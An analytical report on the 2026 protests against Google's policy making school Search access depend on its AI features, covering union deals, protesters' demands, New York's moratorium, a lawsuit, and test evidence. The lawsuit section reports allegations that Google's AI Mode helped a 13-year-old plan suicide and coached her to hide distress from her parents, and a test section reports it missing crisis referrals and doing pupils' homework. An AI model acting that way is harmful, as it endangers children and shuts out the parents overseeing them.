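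Pak objected that Weingarten did not mention AI's other harms. The agreement is mostly about data and disclosure, and it would not ease parents' worries that chatbots stop children from learning to write, or Climate Families' worries about data centers. A harsher post on the National Education Policy Center's website, written before the deal, mocked Weingarten for working with Anthropic at all. It complained that teachers had to upload photographs of their staff IDs to sign up for Claude for Teachers, and that Anthropic was encouraging them to upload student rosters and attendance records. The November terms limit what Anthropic can do with such records but apparently do not stop it from inviting teachers to upload them.

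The National Academy for AI Instruction, a training center in New York City, counts Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI as founding partners along with the two unions, and AI companies have funded it with $23 million, according to Education Week. The academy also decides whether to remove a company from the standard for an uncorrected breach, so it polices companies that help fund it. It calls the standard "a seal of excellence", which has some value to a company selling to schools. Districts that write the terms into their own contracts can presumably enforce them themselves, so the academy is not the only safeguard. Suspicion of the AFT's dealings with technology firms predates this agreement. Campus Labor's *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025) noted that the union issued no press release in December 2023 about a partnership with Microsoft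 that others had announced.

Fairplay, which also campaigns against AI in schools, instead applauded the union leaders for the Microsoft deal in September, though Josh Golin qualified the praise, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*.

The agreement would have done very little about the dispute that brought people to Washington Street, even if Google had signed it. The September standard covers AI products designed and marketed mainly for education. It expressly excludes general-purpose products, including search, even when schools use them. It would almost certainly not cover AI Overviews on a pupil's Chromebook, though it would probably cover Gemini in Classroom and might cover a version of Search that Google built specially for schools. Unless the unions change that definition, this kind of bargaining can't give a district a say over the AI in a general search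 engine, which is what the protesters' campaign has been fighting for since November 3.

### What the unions said about Google's policy

The AFT did criticize Google. It objected to an "all-or-nothing" choice and said that Google had "prioritized its business interests over the education of our children." The statement appears in *Education unions condemn Google's attempt to force AI into schools* (2026), which Education International, a worldwide federation of teachers' unions, published on November 20, nine days after the rally. The National Education Association, the other big national teachers' union, said that "schools should never be forced to use AI" and wanted educators, districts and parents to have time to check that any tool was useful, safe and fair. A union of Google's own workers had also objected by then, Washenko (2026) reported in *Employees call out Google over AI Search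 in schools*.

The AFT's complaint differed somewhat from the protesters', because the union regards the loss of Google's tools as a harm to schools. It said that Google "throws the baby out with the bathwater" by cutting off access, and asked the company to work with educators and families on stronger privacy safeguards, an approach the union had taken with Microsoft and Anthropic. David Siffert, who spoke outside Google's office, and Clancy both saw the loss as an opportunity. Siffert was content for the schools to drop Google altogether, and Clancy wanted the city to wean itself off the company.

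The UFT appears to have made no public statement of its own about the November 3 policy, either before the rally or in the days after it. Its silence is not evidence that it supports Google. In September it joined the AFT in a release that presented the Microsoft agreement as building on New York's ban on screens and AI (AFT). Google's policy now puts pressure on that ban. The national union's criticism may well reflect the views of the UFT's leaders.

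## What the protesters wanted from Google

NPR's *Google employees protest AI in schools policy* (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026) reported that parents and educators in six cities protested on November 11 to get Google to let schools use Search without AI, "the same ask" as in a petition signed by more than 550 Google employees.

The demands at the New York rally were more mixed, and none of the speeches that Pak summarized included that request. The organizers wanted AI out of the city's schools, David Siffert was ready to drop Google, and two protesters carried signs calling for workers' control of technology. The national organizers addressed their main demand to school boards and politicians.

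### Search with the AI switched off

Google would have to add a setting to the Admin Console to grant the request that NPR reported. A student who searched for a book's title would then see links without an AI Overview above them or an option to open AI Mode. The school would only have to turn on Search, which it must do anyway under the November policy.

Many districts evidently want something like this. Amanda Kordeliski, the president of the American Association of School Librarians, told the trade publication K-12 Dive that many colleagues around the country had already stopped students from conversing with the AI in Google's results. NPR's summary also fits Chicago better than New York, since CBS News described the Chicago protest as about both the restriction on Search and Google's embedded AI.

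According to Semblen's digest of the news coverage, *Google ties student Search access to AI tools* (2026), Google says the two are too closely integrated for this, and an Alphabet spokesperson repeated that to CBS News.

Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google for more than a decade before leaving in 2022, suggested to Carrillo that Google might have a legal reason for not letting schools turn off AI Overviews. Large online publishers had sued Google over the damage that AI Overviews did to their business, and their antitrust argument depended on AI Overviews being a separate product from Search. Pizzo said the judge decided that the two were one integrated product and dismissed the cases. An off switch for schools would be evidence that Google can separate them. Antitrust experts whom NPR consulted were not entirely convinced by this theory but did not dismiss it, and Google did not respond to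 questions about it. If Pizzo is right, the risk of serious losses in court would help explain why Google preferred to lose young users of Search.

### AI out of New York City's schools

The coalition called its rally "Tell Google: Get AI out of NYC Schools!", and children's signs carried the same message. Google can't meet most of that demand itself. The coalition addressed its petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, to Mayor Mamdani and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, who can order a systemwide pause.

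The coalition wants the pause to last two years. Its supporters explained in NYC Public School Parents' *Our forum on the risks of using AI in schools* (2025) that the education department would use the time to set up rigorous ways of assessing AI's risks and effects before bringing it into classrooms. The petition's title refers to the city's public schools without specifying grades, and the coalition's complaint about AI trials in high schools confirms that it wants the pause to include older students.

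Two other moratoriums are easy to confuse with this one. The city adopted its own in September, and Fairplay leads a national campaign for a much longer pause, as Fortune (2026) reported in April.

| | Moratorium Coalition's demand | City's rule for 2026–27 | Fairplay's national demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two years | One school year | Five years |
| Grades | All | 2K (for two-year-olds) to grade 8, with limited use in high schools | Pre-K to grade 12, in the US and Canada |
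| Whose use of AI | Anyone's, as the petition's title puts it | Students' | Students' |
| What comes next | AI returns only after the city has a process for assessing it | A panel of students, parents, educators and others makes recommendations | Products that failed safety tests during the pause stay banned |

The city's rule and Fairplay's demand don't apply to a teacher who plans a lesson with a chatbot, but the coalition's broader wording seems to. Most of the coalition's arguments are about children, so it may not have meant to include lesson planning by teachers.

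The larger disagreement is over high schools. The city plans five AI pilots for at most 50,000 high school students, about 5 percent of all its pupils, according to City of New York (2026). The coalition wrote on its event page, *Tell Google*, that Google funds several of them, but did not name the pilots or the amounts. If that is correct, Google could meet part of the demand by withdrawing its money, though the city could presumably look for another sponsor. Pak told readers to ask the mayor to cancel the pilots, which would be more certain to work.

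The clearest statement of exceptions is in a letter that Councilwoman Alexa Aviles drafted with education advocates, quoted by the news syndication site ArcaMax. They asked the city to pause AI in schools "except for education on the multiple risks in employing the technology" until it had developed guardrails with public and expert input. Under that exception, a class could study how chatbots make mistakes but not use one to write an essay.

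The coalition's plans for students with disabilities are less clear. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Axios that technology has many benefits for students with special needs and those learning English, and that "we shouldn't throw that out" (*AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 2026). The city's rule partly addresses this concern. According to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, it exempts assistive technology that a student receives under a formal disability plan and lets students with disabilities and English learners keep other necessary tools.

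Google could not meet the demand in the rally's title on its own, because other companies also sell AI to schools. MORE-UFT complained about HMH, a publisher that supplies one of the three reading curricula the city allows. Many superintendents chose it under a large five-year contract, and the caucus says the company has since "morphed" into an AI company that also produces curriculum. Much as with Search, the schools chose a product and the AI arrived later. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) concluded that it was technically very difficult for districts to keep generative AI away from most students now that so many digital tools include it.

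### Families and educators in charge

Four Norms gave the national protests the message that "educators and families should shape our kids' classrooms, not Big Tech." It called on school boards and elected officials to stop letting technology companies have "more say in our public schools than the people who know our kids best." It also asked parents who couldn't attend to email their school board or superintendent and to find out which AI tools were running on their child's school devices.

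Google would not have to do anything specific. A school board could respond, for example, by debating AI products in public before approving them or by giving parents and teachers seats on the committee that chooses software. In New York, parents have to persuade the mayor, who controls the school system.

Well before November, coalition members were complaining about who makes decisions about AI in schools, mainly in reference to the city. In the spring, Clancy objected to the "anti-democratic way that AI is being forced into schools." MORE-UFT wrote that Mamdani's silence on AI had left an opening for people who might be following corporate priorities, such as "Google GSV fellows" involved in policy.

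Families and educators don't all agree about AI, so letting them decide could also mean keeping it. Hank Thiele, a superintendent in Illinois, told Carrillo that Google's "AI or nothing" approach had been poorly received and might have badly damaged schools' trust in the company. But his district, which has only high schools, is still working out how students should use AI, and he wants to keep up with the technology. If parents and teachers there chose Gemini, they would be exercising the control that Four Norms calls for, but people who want AI out of schools would not get their way.

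A temporary pause reduces this conflict. When the city settled on a one-year pause in September, Fairplay's campaign director, David Monahan, told Fortune (2026) that the schools needed two years "to craft the most democratic and durable policy". On that view, the moratorium protects the public's chance to decide, and the public might eventually accept some AI.

### Leaving Google, and workers' control

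Siffert's suggestion would not require Google to do anything. Its scope is uncertain, because in Pak's paraphrase Siffert was willing to get rid of Google entirely but then mentioned replacing only search. The city would have to choose and vet another search engine to replace Search, and getting rid of Google entirely would mean moving classes out of Classroom and Docs and deciding what to do with the city's Chromebooks.

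In places, the coalition seemed to want schools to drop Google itself, not just its AI. It wrote on its event page that Google "has no place in NYC Public Schools", and the page's web address omits the word "AI", though the address may just be an abbreviation of the title. If the city's schools stopped using Google, pupils would no longer need an AI-free Google Search, but they could still encounter AI in whatever replaced it.

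The two signs calling for workers' control of technology don't specify which workers. Judging by their petition, Google's own employees might well give schools Search without AI if they controlled the company's products. If teachers controlled the technology in their classrooms, parents would have to accept the teachers' choices, which is hard to reconcile with Four Norms' demand that families also have a say. Either way, Google could not meet the demand by revising a policy. Nothing in Pak's report suggests that the other groups shared it.

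### If Google gave in on Search

Google could fully satisfy the demand that NPR reported by letting administrators turn on Search without AI. That would probably also settle the AFT's complaint about an all-or-nothing choice.

The coalition would get part of what it wants. Until the city's one-year moratorium ended, a seventh-grader in New York would have neither Gemini, which the moratorium blocks, nor Google's AI search results at school. But an eleventh-grader could still be in one of the pilots, and both children might still use other companies' AI. The coalition would have to get the rest from the mayor.

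Parents who answered Four Norms' call would like the outcome but might still object because Google would have made the decision by itself and could reverse it the following year. A district that wanted lasting control would need a contract or a law that prevented a reversal.

Siffert would have a weaker case for leaving, because schools would no longer have to choose between Search and their own rules on AI, but the two women with the signs would be no closer to workers' control.

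### Whether it was blackmail

The coalition accused Google of deciding "to blackmail us because of our strong AI protections." *Google offers tepid response to accusations it would hold Search hostage* (Farrell, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had called the policy "extortion." Kelly Gonez of the Los Angeles school board called it a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage" at a meeting that Merod covered. By November 9, the Guardian was reporting criticism from parents and teachers across the country, in an article that Slashdot excerpted in *Parents and Teachers Decry Google Pledge To Yank Search* (2026).

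The argument behind these words is roughly that Google can force a school district to choose between its rule on AI and its search engine. The district may have decided that AI is bad for its younger pupils, but its teachers also rely on Google Search for unrelated reasons. If Google then makes Search available only with AI, the district can keep its rule only by giving up Search. If it drops the rule instead, it does so because it needs Search, without having been persuaded that AI is good for children.

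Google responded that schools can choose, promising "more choice, not less" in a social media post quoted by Rogelberg and saying in another that "schools are in control." Eng apparently saw the separate switches for Gemini and Search as a partial retreat, but Semblen reports that a Google spokesperson told Ars Technica the policy had not changed. Farrell thought Google had ignored the basis of the criticism, which seems right, since the several switches it offered schools did not include the one the critics were asking for.

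Google has a better defense than the one it gave. Companies often stop making old versions of their products, and customers who preferred the old version don't usually call it blackmail. Jose Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology and former president of Goucher College, told Rogelberg that Google and other companies seemed to be streamlining and integrating their AI, "surely reducing internal costs". Wanting to maintain one search engine instead of two is an ordinary commercial reason to refuse schools a special version, whatever a company thinks of their AI bans.

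It also isn't obvious that the policy left schools worse off. In July, Common Sense Media (2026) noted that Google gave schools no way to turn off the AI in Search, and that a school that objected could block google.com. Schools therefore already had to choose between Search with AI and no Google Search. Google has since added the Guided Learning version and changed what happens if a school does nothing.

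Critics can reply that July is the wrong starting point, because schools came to rely on Google Search when it was a list of links. Google added the AI later and gave them no way to refuse it, so they have lost something compared with what they originally adopted. Until now, a district with an AI ban could treat AI Overviews as something Google had imposed on it. From 2027, under the new default, they will appear there only if an administrator turns them on.

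The pressure this puts on a district depends on how much it relies on Google, and schools can't easily stop using the company's products. LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026) described Search, Chromebooks and Gmail as having long been "quietly in the background" of students' lives. American schools had spent more than $30 billion on laptops for students by 2024, according to Rogelberg, and by 2017 Chromebooks already made up more than half of the devices going to classrooms.

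But they don't have to, because Google is withholding only Search, and other search engines exist. Carrillo reported that even advocates of less classroom technology know that losing the ability to "Google" something will be an issue for teachers. That is a real problem, but a much smaller one than losing the software pupils use to do and hand in their work. "If Google doesn't reconsider their position, we will explore other search options," said Samuels, New York's schools chancellor, according to a report by the Israeli news site Ynetnews that Semblen quotes.

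Google also needs the schools. According to Rogelberg, education accounted for 60 percent of the worldwide Chromebook market as of 2025. In a 2020 internal presentation, Google employees described the value of reaching children at school: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." A Google spokesperson has said that the documents "mischaracterized our work." When a district moves its pupils to another search engine, Google loses some of that loyalty.

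The experts Rogelberg interviewed thought the policy could backfire on Google for this reason. Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and former teacher, could guess the business motive for pushing AI on schools but asked, "from a pure learning angle, why?" Bowen said AI subverts learning, which requires hard work, and that many teachers are therefore encouraged to use it sparingly. They might use it to write lesson plans, for example, but would not have students look things up with it. By adding AI to search, Google has tied its search engine to the use of AI these teachers are most likely to reject.

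"Blackmail" is too strong a word for New York's situation. The city has the staff to test another search engine and enough pupils that Google would not want to lose them. A rural district with one technology employee is in a weaker position. That employee would have to vet the alternatives before early 2027, while turning Google Search back on takes a few clicks. Such a district does have a choice, but Google has made one option much easier than the other.

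## The evidence behind the protesters' claims

A district deciding whether to keep Google Search also has to judge whether its AI is bad for children, as the organizers of the November 11 rallies told parents it was. In *Tell Google*, the Moratorium Coalition warned New York parents about their children's mental health, homework and personal data, and about pollution from data centers. Four Norms told a national audience that Google's products had not improved learning. The two groups' evidence is good on homework, fairly good on how Google's AI responds to children in distress, and thin on learning and the environment. Both also relied on a lawsuit that no court has ruled on.

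### The lawsuit over AI Mode

The parents of a seventh grader in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued Google in California under the names John and Jane Doe. Their daughter, whom they call Emma, was 13 and had chatted for months with Google's AI on a school Chromebook, according to the New York Times story excerpted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026). Her school had blocked the Gemini app and OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report in The New Indian Express, *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). But she could still use AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search.

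The family alleges that Emma was a happy girl with excellent grades and no history of mental illness until she began using AI Mode heavily in December 2025. By March 2026 she was allegedly exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a case page by one of the two law firms representing her, alleges that the chatbot persuaded her she had severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. On March 17 the school's monitoring software flagged a document she had written, and her parents intervened. Emma survived and now goes to therapy every week. (Anyone in the US in a similar crisis can call or text 988.)

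Accounts differ on how the warning reached her parents. AFP reported that the school notified them. The law firm says the warning came from a counselor who had left the school nine months earlier but still received the alerts because of a setup error. In both versions the alert came from another company's software, and the family says Google's products never sent one. Four Norms included student surveillance in its complaints about school technology, but in this case surveillance may have saved a child's life.

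Both groups of organizers apparently got the filing date wrong. The coalition gave Thursday, November 5, the day Reuters published its story. Four Norms gave the day after Google's announcement, probably because the law firm's November 4 press release says it sued "today". But the Times and AFP both say Monday. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), an article on a little-known website, links to the complaint and gives a filing date of November 2 and a case number, 26CV507724. The family therefore sued the day before Google announced its policy, so the suit was not a response to it.

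The family is suing Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in Santa Clara County Superior Court, in Google's home county. Bot Mutiny lists eight claims. Two are for strict liability, which broadly requires the family to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that Google was careless. Three are for negligence, which does require carelessness. The others are for fraudulent concealment, negligent infliction of emotional distress and a violation of California's Companion Chatbot Law. That law took effect in 2026, so it presumably does not cover the chats from December 2025. Google may well also argue that a feature of a search engine is not a companion chatbot.

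The lawyers argue that Google put a dangerous product into software that children have to use for school, without telling their parents. They say Emma never went looking for a chatbot, because AI Mode first appeared in response to an ordinary search. They also allege that Google's leaders, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, knew that the model released that December, Gemini 3 Flash, was unsafe and rushed its release to catch up with competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint cites KORA, a nonprofit research project, as finding that Gemini 3 Flash scored 33 percent lower on safety than its predecessor and handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately only 7 percent of the time.

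Google has said little so far. "We are reviewing the claims in the lawsuit and we take this very seriously," its spokesperson Jose Castaneda told AFP. The company says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass those safeguards. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, answered that Emma "was able to keep going back over and over and over again."

The chat records should show what AI Mode told her, but the public has not seen them in full. Causation will be harder to establish. A child who is becoming ill may talk to a chatbot more because she is ill, so the timing alone can't show whether the family's explanation is right. The coalition went further than the evidence when it told parents that the chats "resulted in suicidal ideation." Four Norms more carefully attributed the claim to the lawsuit, though it did so under the words "Kids are getting hurt." The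 courts may never decide the question. In January, Google and the startup Character.AI agreed to settle several suits by the families of teenagers, according to The New Indian Express.

One part of the case supports the protesters regardless of what caused Emma's illness. Her school had decided against chatbots and blocked two, but she could still use one because Google had built it into Search. If Google offers the options the press has described, from 2027 a school like hers could prevent this by leaving Search off or by choosing the version that replaces open-ended chat with Guided Learning. Google's new policy will disable the AI features in Search by default because it turns off all of Search, although AFP wrote that it would not.

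Liddell advised schools to turn off Search until Google removes AI Mode or makes it safe for every student. The coalition called it blackmail when Google made turning off Search the alternative to accepting its AI.

On December 1, three weeks after the rally, Liddell's firm and three other legal organizations also filed a class action in a federal court in Texas on behalf of American students and parents, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). They want the court to order Google to disable the AI features in its education products. That case may therefore depend less on what happened to any one child.

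### Children in distress

For evidence beyond one family, the coalition quoted a news article about a test by Common Sense Media, whose *Google Search* (2026) describes the test in full. From May 19 to July 1, researchers ran more than 2,600 searches and chats through AI Overviews and AI Mode. They used accounts set up for an 11-year-old, whose parent managed the settings, and for a 15-year-old without active supervision. Google's filter for explicit content was on throughout. *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids* (Klein, 2026) gives June 1 as the end of the test, but it also describes a wrong answer about the June 20 music charts, so July 1 is probably right.

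A quarter of the prompts (652) concerned mental health. For each feature, the researchers picked out 214 that were serious enough to call for a crisis line or a referral to medical help, and counted how often the answer included one.

| | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| All serious prompts | 58% | 77% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 71% if explicit, about 50% if indirect | 96% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
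| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
| Drugs and alcohol | 63% | 77% |

AI Overviews gave no suitable referral about 90 times out of 214. When a tester boasted of going three days without sleep, a possible sign of mania, it replied "grindset locked in!" When a tester using the 15-year-old's account wrote about drinking every day, AI Mode gave a cheerful list of hangover tips. Both features sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had closed in 2023.

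Common Sense Media set its own threshold of suitable referrals in at least 95 percent of serious cases, after looking at standards for human crisis workers. AI Mode passed on suicidal thoughts, while AI Overviews received the failing grade for suicide. Emma was using AI Mode, so the test supports her family's case less clearly than the coalition implied by putting the two together on its page.

The 96 percent is also hard to reconcile with KORA's 7 percent. KORA's figure is for the model, while Common Sense Media tested the finished search feature. That test took place at least two months after Emma's crisis, and Google may have improved the feature in between. The two groups may also have defined an appropriate answer differently. Common Sense Media mostly counted referrals, and an answer can include a crisis line's number and still be bad.

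Another result is closer to what Liddell described. After a user disclosed a crisis, AI Mode let the conversation continue, even on to other subjects, and did not regularly direct the user to a person. Google's Gemini chatbot already tries to direct such users to human help and ends some harmful conversations. A safeguard that works on a single message can still fail when a child sends thousands, and a test of short exchanges would mostly miss such failures.

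The researchers also noticed a tone like the one Kelly Clancy complained about at the rally. Both features described themselves as happy to help, and AI Mode told one tester that it was "always available". But both reliably turned down romantic advances and directed lonely users toward other people.

Google told Klein it could not replicate many of the results and that its own testing produced better answers. *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (Grabenstein, 2026) quotes a statement in which Google called the test "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" that did not reflect how people use Search. Google also argued that assuming a user is in crisis could do harm.

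Google has a point about the indirect prompts. A teenager who types "I don't see the point in doing anything anymore" may be suicidal, or may just be fed up with homework. But AI Overviews also missed 29 percent of the explicit statements, and Common Sense Media cites clinical research that found that offering help to someone who doesn't need it causes no harm. Google couldn't reproduce particular answers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same prompt often gets a different answer the next time. For that reason, the researchers ran many prompts repeatedly and based their conclusions on rates across hundreds of prompts.

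The coalition quoted Common Sense Media's rating of "unacceptable risk", the worst of five levels. The organization gives it to any product that fails severely and more than rarely, whatever its strengths, so the rating doesn't mean that most answers are harmful. On simple factual questions, for example, AI Overviews was right 85 to 90 percent of the time and AI Mode at least 90 percent. Both did worse when a question contained a false assumption, such as a Supreme Court ruling that never happened. AI Overviews answered about half of those questions as if the assumption were true.

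Common Sense Media takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some of the products it rates. It showed Google a draft and corrected factual errors, but Google had no say over the ratings. Google says it has since fixed some of the problems, but the researchers had not checked those fixes when they published.

For schools, the test's main weakness is that the researchers used family accounts instead of school accounts. They say that Google gives everyone under 18 the same Search, so the results probably carry over, but a school's own filters could change what a pupil sees. The test also measured answers to researchers posing as children, so it cannot show how many real children Google's AI has harmed.

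### Homework

According to the article the coalition quoted, Google's tool "completed kids' homework every time". In the test, Common Sense Media gave AI Mode 180 assignments, half math problem sets and half humanities essays, and each time it produced something a pupil could hand in. "The chatbot was very happy to do our homework for us," Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Klein. Torney added that other Gemini products sometimes push back and suggest working on the problem together.

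The test's perfect score is easy to believe because a general chatbot will write an essay on request unless its maker prevents it. Anyone with access to AI Mode can repeat the test with a worksheet. The test doesn't measure how often pupils use AI Mode this way. Three quarters of Americans aged 9 to 17 use the AI answers in search results, according to a Common Sense Media survey that Grabenstein cites, but reading a summary is different from handing in an essay written by a chatbot.

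Justin Reich of MIT told Grabenstein that some teachers no longer felt able to send their students to Google, though he had not surveyed teachers systematically. He thought a technology company had to fix the problem because teachers realistically could not.

Google responded with Guided Learning, which it announced for Search four months after the test. Common Sense Media had recommended something similar, that Search should help students learn instead of giving them a finished answer when a search from a student account looks like homework. It had also recommended giving schools a separate switch for the AI in Search, but Google did not provide one.

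A determined fourteen-year-old could probably get around Guided Learning. In January, Common Sense Media tested the version of the Gemini app for schools and rated it "High Risk", one level better than its rating for Search. It found that pupils could easily switch out of the app's Guided Learning mode, and that the app would write full essays when asked. Google may have designed the version for Search differently, and nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of it.

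### Whether Google's products help children learn

Four Norms wrote that Chromebooks, Google Classroom and Gemini are everywhere in schools, "but there's no evidence they've improved learning." It linked to sources for its other complaints about Google but not for this one.

The claim is wrong if it is meant to cover Gemini anywhere in the world. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the trial that Google cites for Guided Learning. The trial found a gain in math of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google has an obvious interest in the result, but the random assignment rules out the usual explanation that keener pupils or better schools had adopted the tool first.

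Four Norms has a stronger case if it meant American schools. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a nonprofit's library of online lessons, with an AI tutor added. Scores rose slightly, about as much as they do with Khan Academy alone. Pupils seldom opened the tutor, so the trial provides little evidence about how it affects children who use it. The trial is more useful for predicting what happens when a district switches on a tutor and leaves children to find it.

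A third trial, reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026), found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. The trial involved 30 instructors at an American university and compared sections of the same course with and without the tutor. The drop is larger than the gain in Sierra Leone, but the two aren't directly comparable because the Sierra Leone trial measured schoolchildren's math scores and this one measured adults' course grades.

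Teachers' involvement may partly explain the different results. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, while in Tennessee the AI tutor was optional and few pupils wanted it. Three trials that differ in country, age, subject and software can't establish that teachers made the difference, but they make it hard to believe that AI tutors reliably help or that they never do.

All three trials tested tutors, so they are mainly relevant to the Guided Learning version of Search. The university result shows that a product designed as a tutor can still leave students worse off. Four Norms is right on the narrower point that Google has offered no evidence that AI Overviews or AI Mode helps children learn.

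None of the trials tested Chromebooks or Classroom either. Four Norms added that test scores are falling, but so much else has changed in schools that the fall doesn't show what effect Google's products had.

### Future customers

Some of the evidence about Google's motives comes from the company's internal documents. The coalition linked to an NBC News story of January 23, 2026, about documents that describe Google's work in schools as a way to create a "pipeline of future users". These documents appear to include the 2020 presentation on children's loyalty.

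Employees' internal documents are better evidence of motive than anything a critic can infer from outside. But it is normal for a company to want schoolchildren to become customers, and it can want that while selling schools something useful. The 2020 presentation helps explain why Google wanted to be in classrooms, but it predates Gemini and doesn't explain why Google decided six years later to tie Search to AI.

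Emma's lawyers make a more recent accusation, that Google spread Gemini through its school products in 2025 to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic on user numbers. So far this is only their allegation, but documents about the decision could come out if the case reaches the exchange of evidence.

### Pupils' data

"The price of a public education shouldn't be kids' personal data," the coalition wrote, linking to two data cases, neither of them about Google. One was a $17.25 million settlement involving PowerSchool and Chicago's schools. The other was a suit by California parents against the maker of i-Ready, a learning program.

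The coalition could have pointed to a case in which a group of parents accused Google of using pupils' data to create, improve and market the products it sells to schools. Google acknowledged that it collects data through its education products but called the allegations false, Government Technology reported. The company said it never uses information from Workspace for Education, its package of school software, for targeted advertising, and that it requires schools to get parents' consent when needed.

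In what appears to be the same case, Google argued that it did not need parents' consent because it had the schools' consent, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025). It also argued that the federal law on children's online privacy overrides the state laws the parents relied on. To a parent who objects to Google's presence in the classroom, the first argument is close to the original complaint, because it means the school agreed on the family's behalf.

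Google's promise about advertising is clear, but it leaves room for other uses, such as improving its products. The promise applies to Workspace for Education, whose main products include Gmail and Gemini, and it is unclear whether it also covers what a pupil types into AI Mode.

In June 2026 Google told parents that it would save the images, files, audio and video their children upload to Search, and would use them to develop its services, including AI models. Common Sense Media reports that the setting was on by default for children whose activity history was already on, and that Google announced no exception for minors. Parents could turn it off. The notice concerned accounts that families manage, so it may not apply at school. Common Sense Media still rated Google Search a "Moderate Risk" on data, its best rating on any of the eight principles.

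Emma's parents' complaint is nearly the opposite of the coalition's. They allege that Google withholds records of pupils' chats from schools and families, although an adult with a personal account can see a complete history. A parent could reasonably want Google to hold less data and also want to see everything it does hold. But for parents to see what a chatbot told their child, someone has to store a record that also includes the child's most private questions.

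### Data centers

The coalition blamed very large data centers for polluting air and water and speeding up global warming. Data centers' electricity use is growing fast. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put it at about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge* (2026). In November the agency projected that it would roughly double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That implies nearly 400 terawatt-hours a year of new demand from AI.

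These figures support the coalition's concern about growth. But they measure electricity use, and the damage depends on how a power company generates that electricity and where a data center gets its cooling water. They also cover all uses of data centers worldwide, and the IEA figures do not show schools' share separately.

By a rough calculation, the schools' share is probably very small. New York has about a million pupils. If each of them got twenty AI answers a day for 180 school days, and each answer used a full watt-hour of electricity (a round number chosen for illustration), the total would be 3.6 gigawatt-hours a year, less than one part in 100,000 of what the world's data centers used in 2025. This excludes the electricity Google uses to train its models, but Google would train them whether or not New York's pupils had access.

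A member of Climate Families might answer that every large source of demand consists of small ones, and that a company that puts AI into all its searches creates demand nobody asked for. That is a fair argument against AI Overviews in general, but it gives a school board little reason to treat its own pupils' searches as a climate problem. Some of the remedies might not help anyway, because a district plug-in that hides the AI answer saves no electricity if Google still generates it.

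## Responses from City Hall, Albany and inside Google

By early December 2026, nobody with the power to grant the protesters' main demands had done so. Mayor Mamdani had condemned Google, but there was no sign that he had cancelled the AI pilots in high schools. The New York Focus Act was still a bill. Google was still offering schools Search with AI or no Search at all, although it had said the plan was not final. Hundreds of its employees had asked it to change course.

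There is no evidence that the rally caused any of these responses. The city announced its AI rules in September, the mayor criticized Google eight days before the rally, and the employees were asking for something schools and parents had wanted since the announcement.

### The mayor's statement

Mamdani replied to Google on November 3, within hours of its blog post. "No corporation should have the power to dictate how we teach our children," he wrote on X, in a post that Rubin quotes. He added that public schools exist to serve students, "not to grow the profit margins of Big Tech," and accused the company of using monopoly power to force AI into the city's schools.

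Other politicians said similar things, but Mamdani runs a school system, and parents had been counting on his authority over it since the spring. Bamberger reported in the New York Daily News, in *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*, that protesters at the April rally at City Hall asked Mamdani to break with his schools chancellor, and one pointed out that he could simply give the order.

He could also order the schools to stop using Google Search, but he can't make Google build a version without AI. In the passages of his post that Rubin quotes, he does neither. Chancellor Samuels's remark about exploring other search options came closest to a threat.

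### What the city's own rules imply for Search

The city's position on AI had changed a great deal by then. According to Hidalgo's *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (2026), an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC, the city's first guidelines, issued in March, restricted nothing. GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reported that 29 of the 51 City Council members signed a letter in June saying that parents and teachers had not been involved enough in the guidance and that it did not address student privacy. The one-year moratorium followed on September 2.

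Kelly Clancy, an organizer, told the New York Times that the moratorium existed because parents had spoken out. Organizers have a reason to credit their own campaigns, but Council Member Rita Joseph said much the same to parents at the mayor's announcement: "You signed petitions. You filled our inboxes. Government listened." The long campaign therefore probably influenced the September policy, though nobody has shown that the November rally had any effect.

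The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the school system, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city also bans companion chatbots in every grade, and Hidalgo adds that it blocks ChatGPT, Claude and similar services for high school students too. New York City Public Schools says teachers can still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade, monitor behavior or decide whether a pupil moves up a grade.

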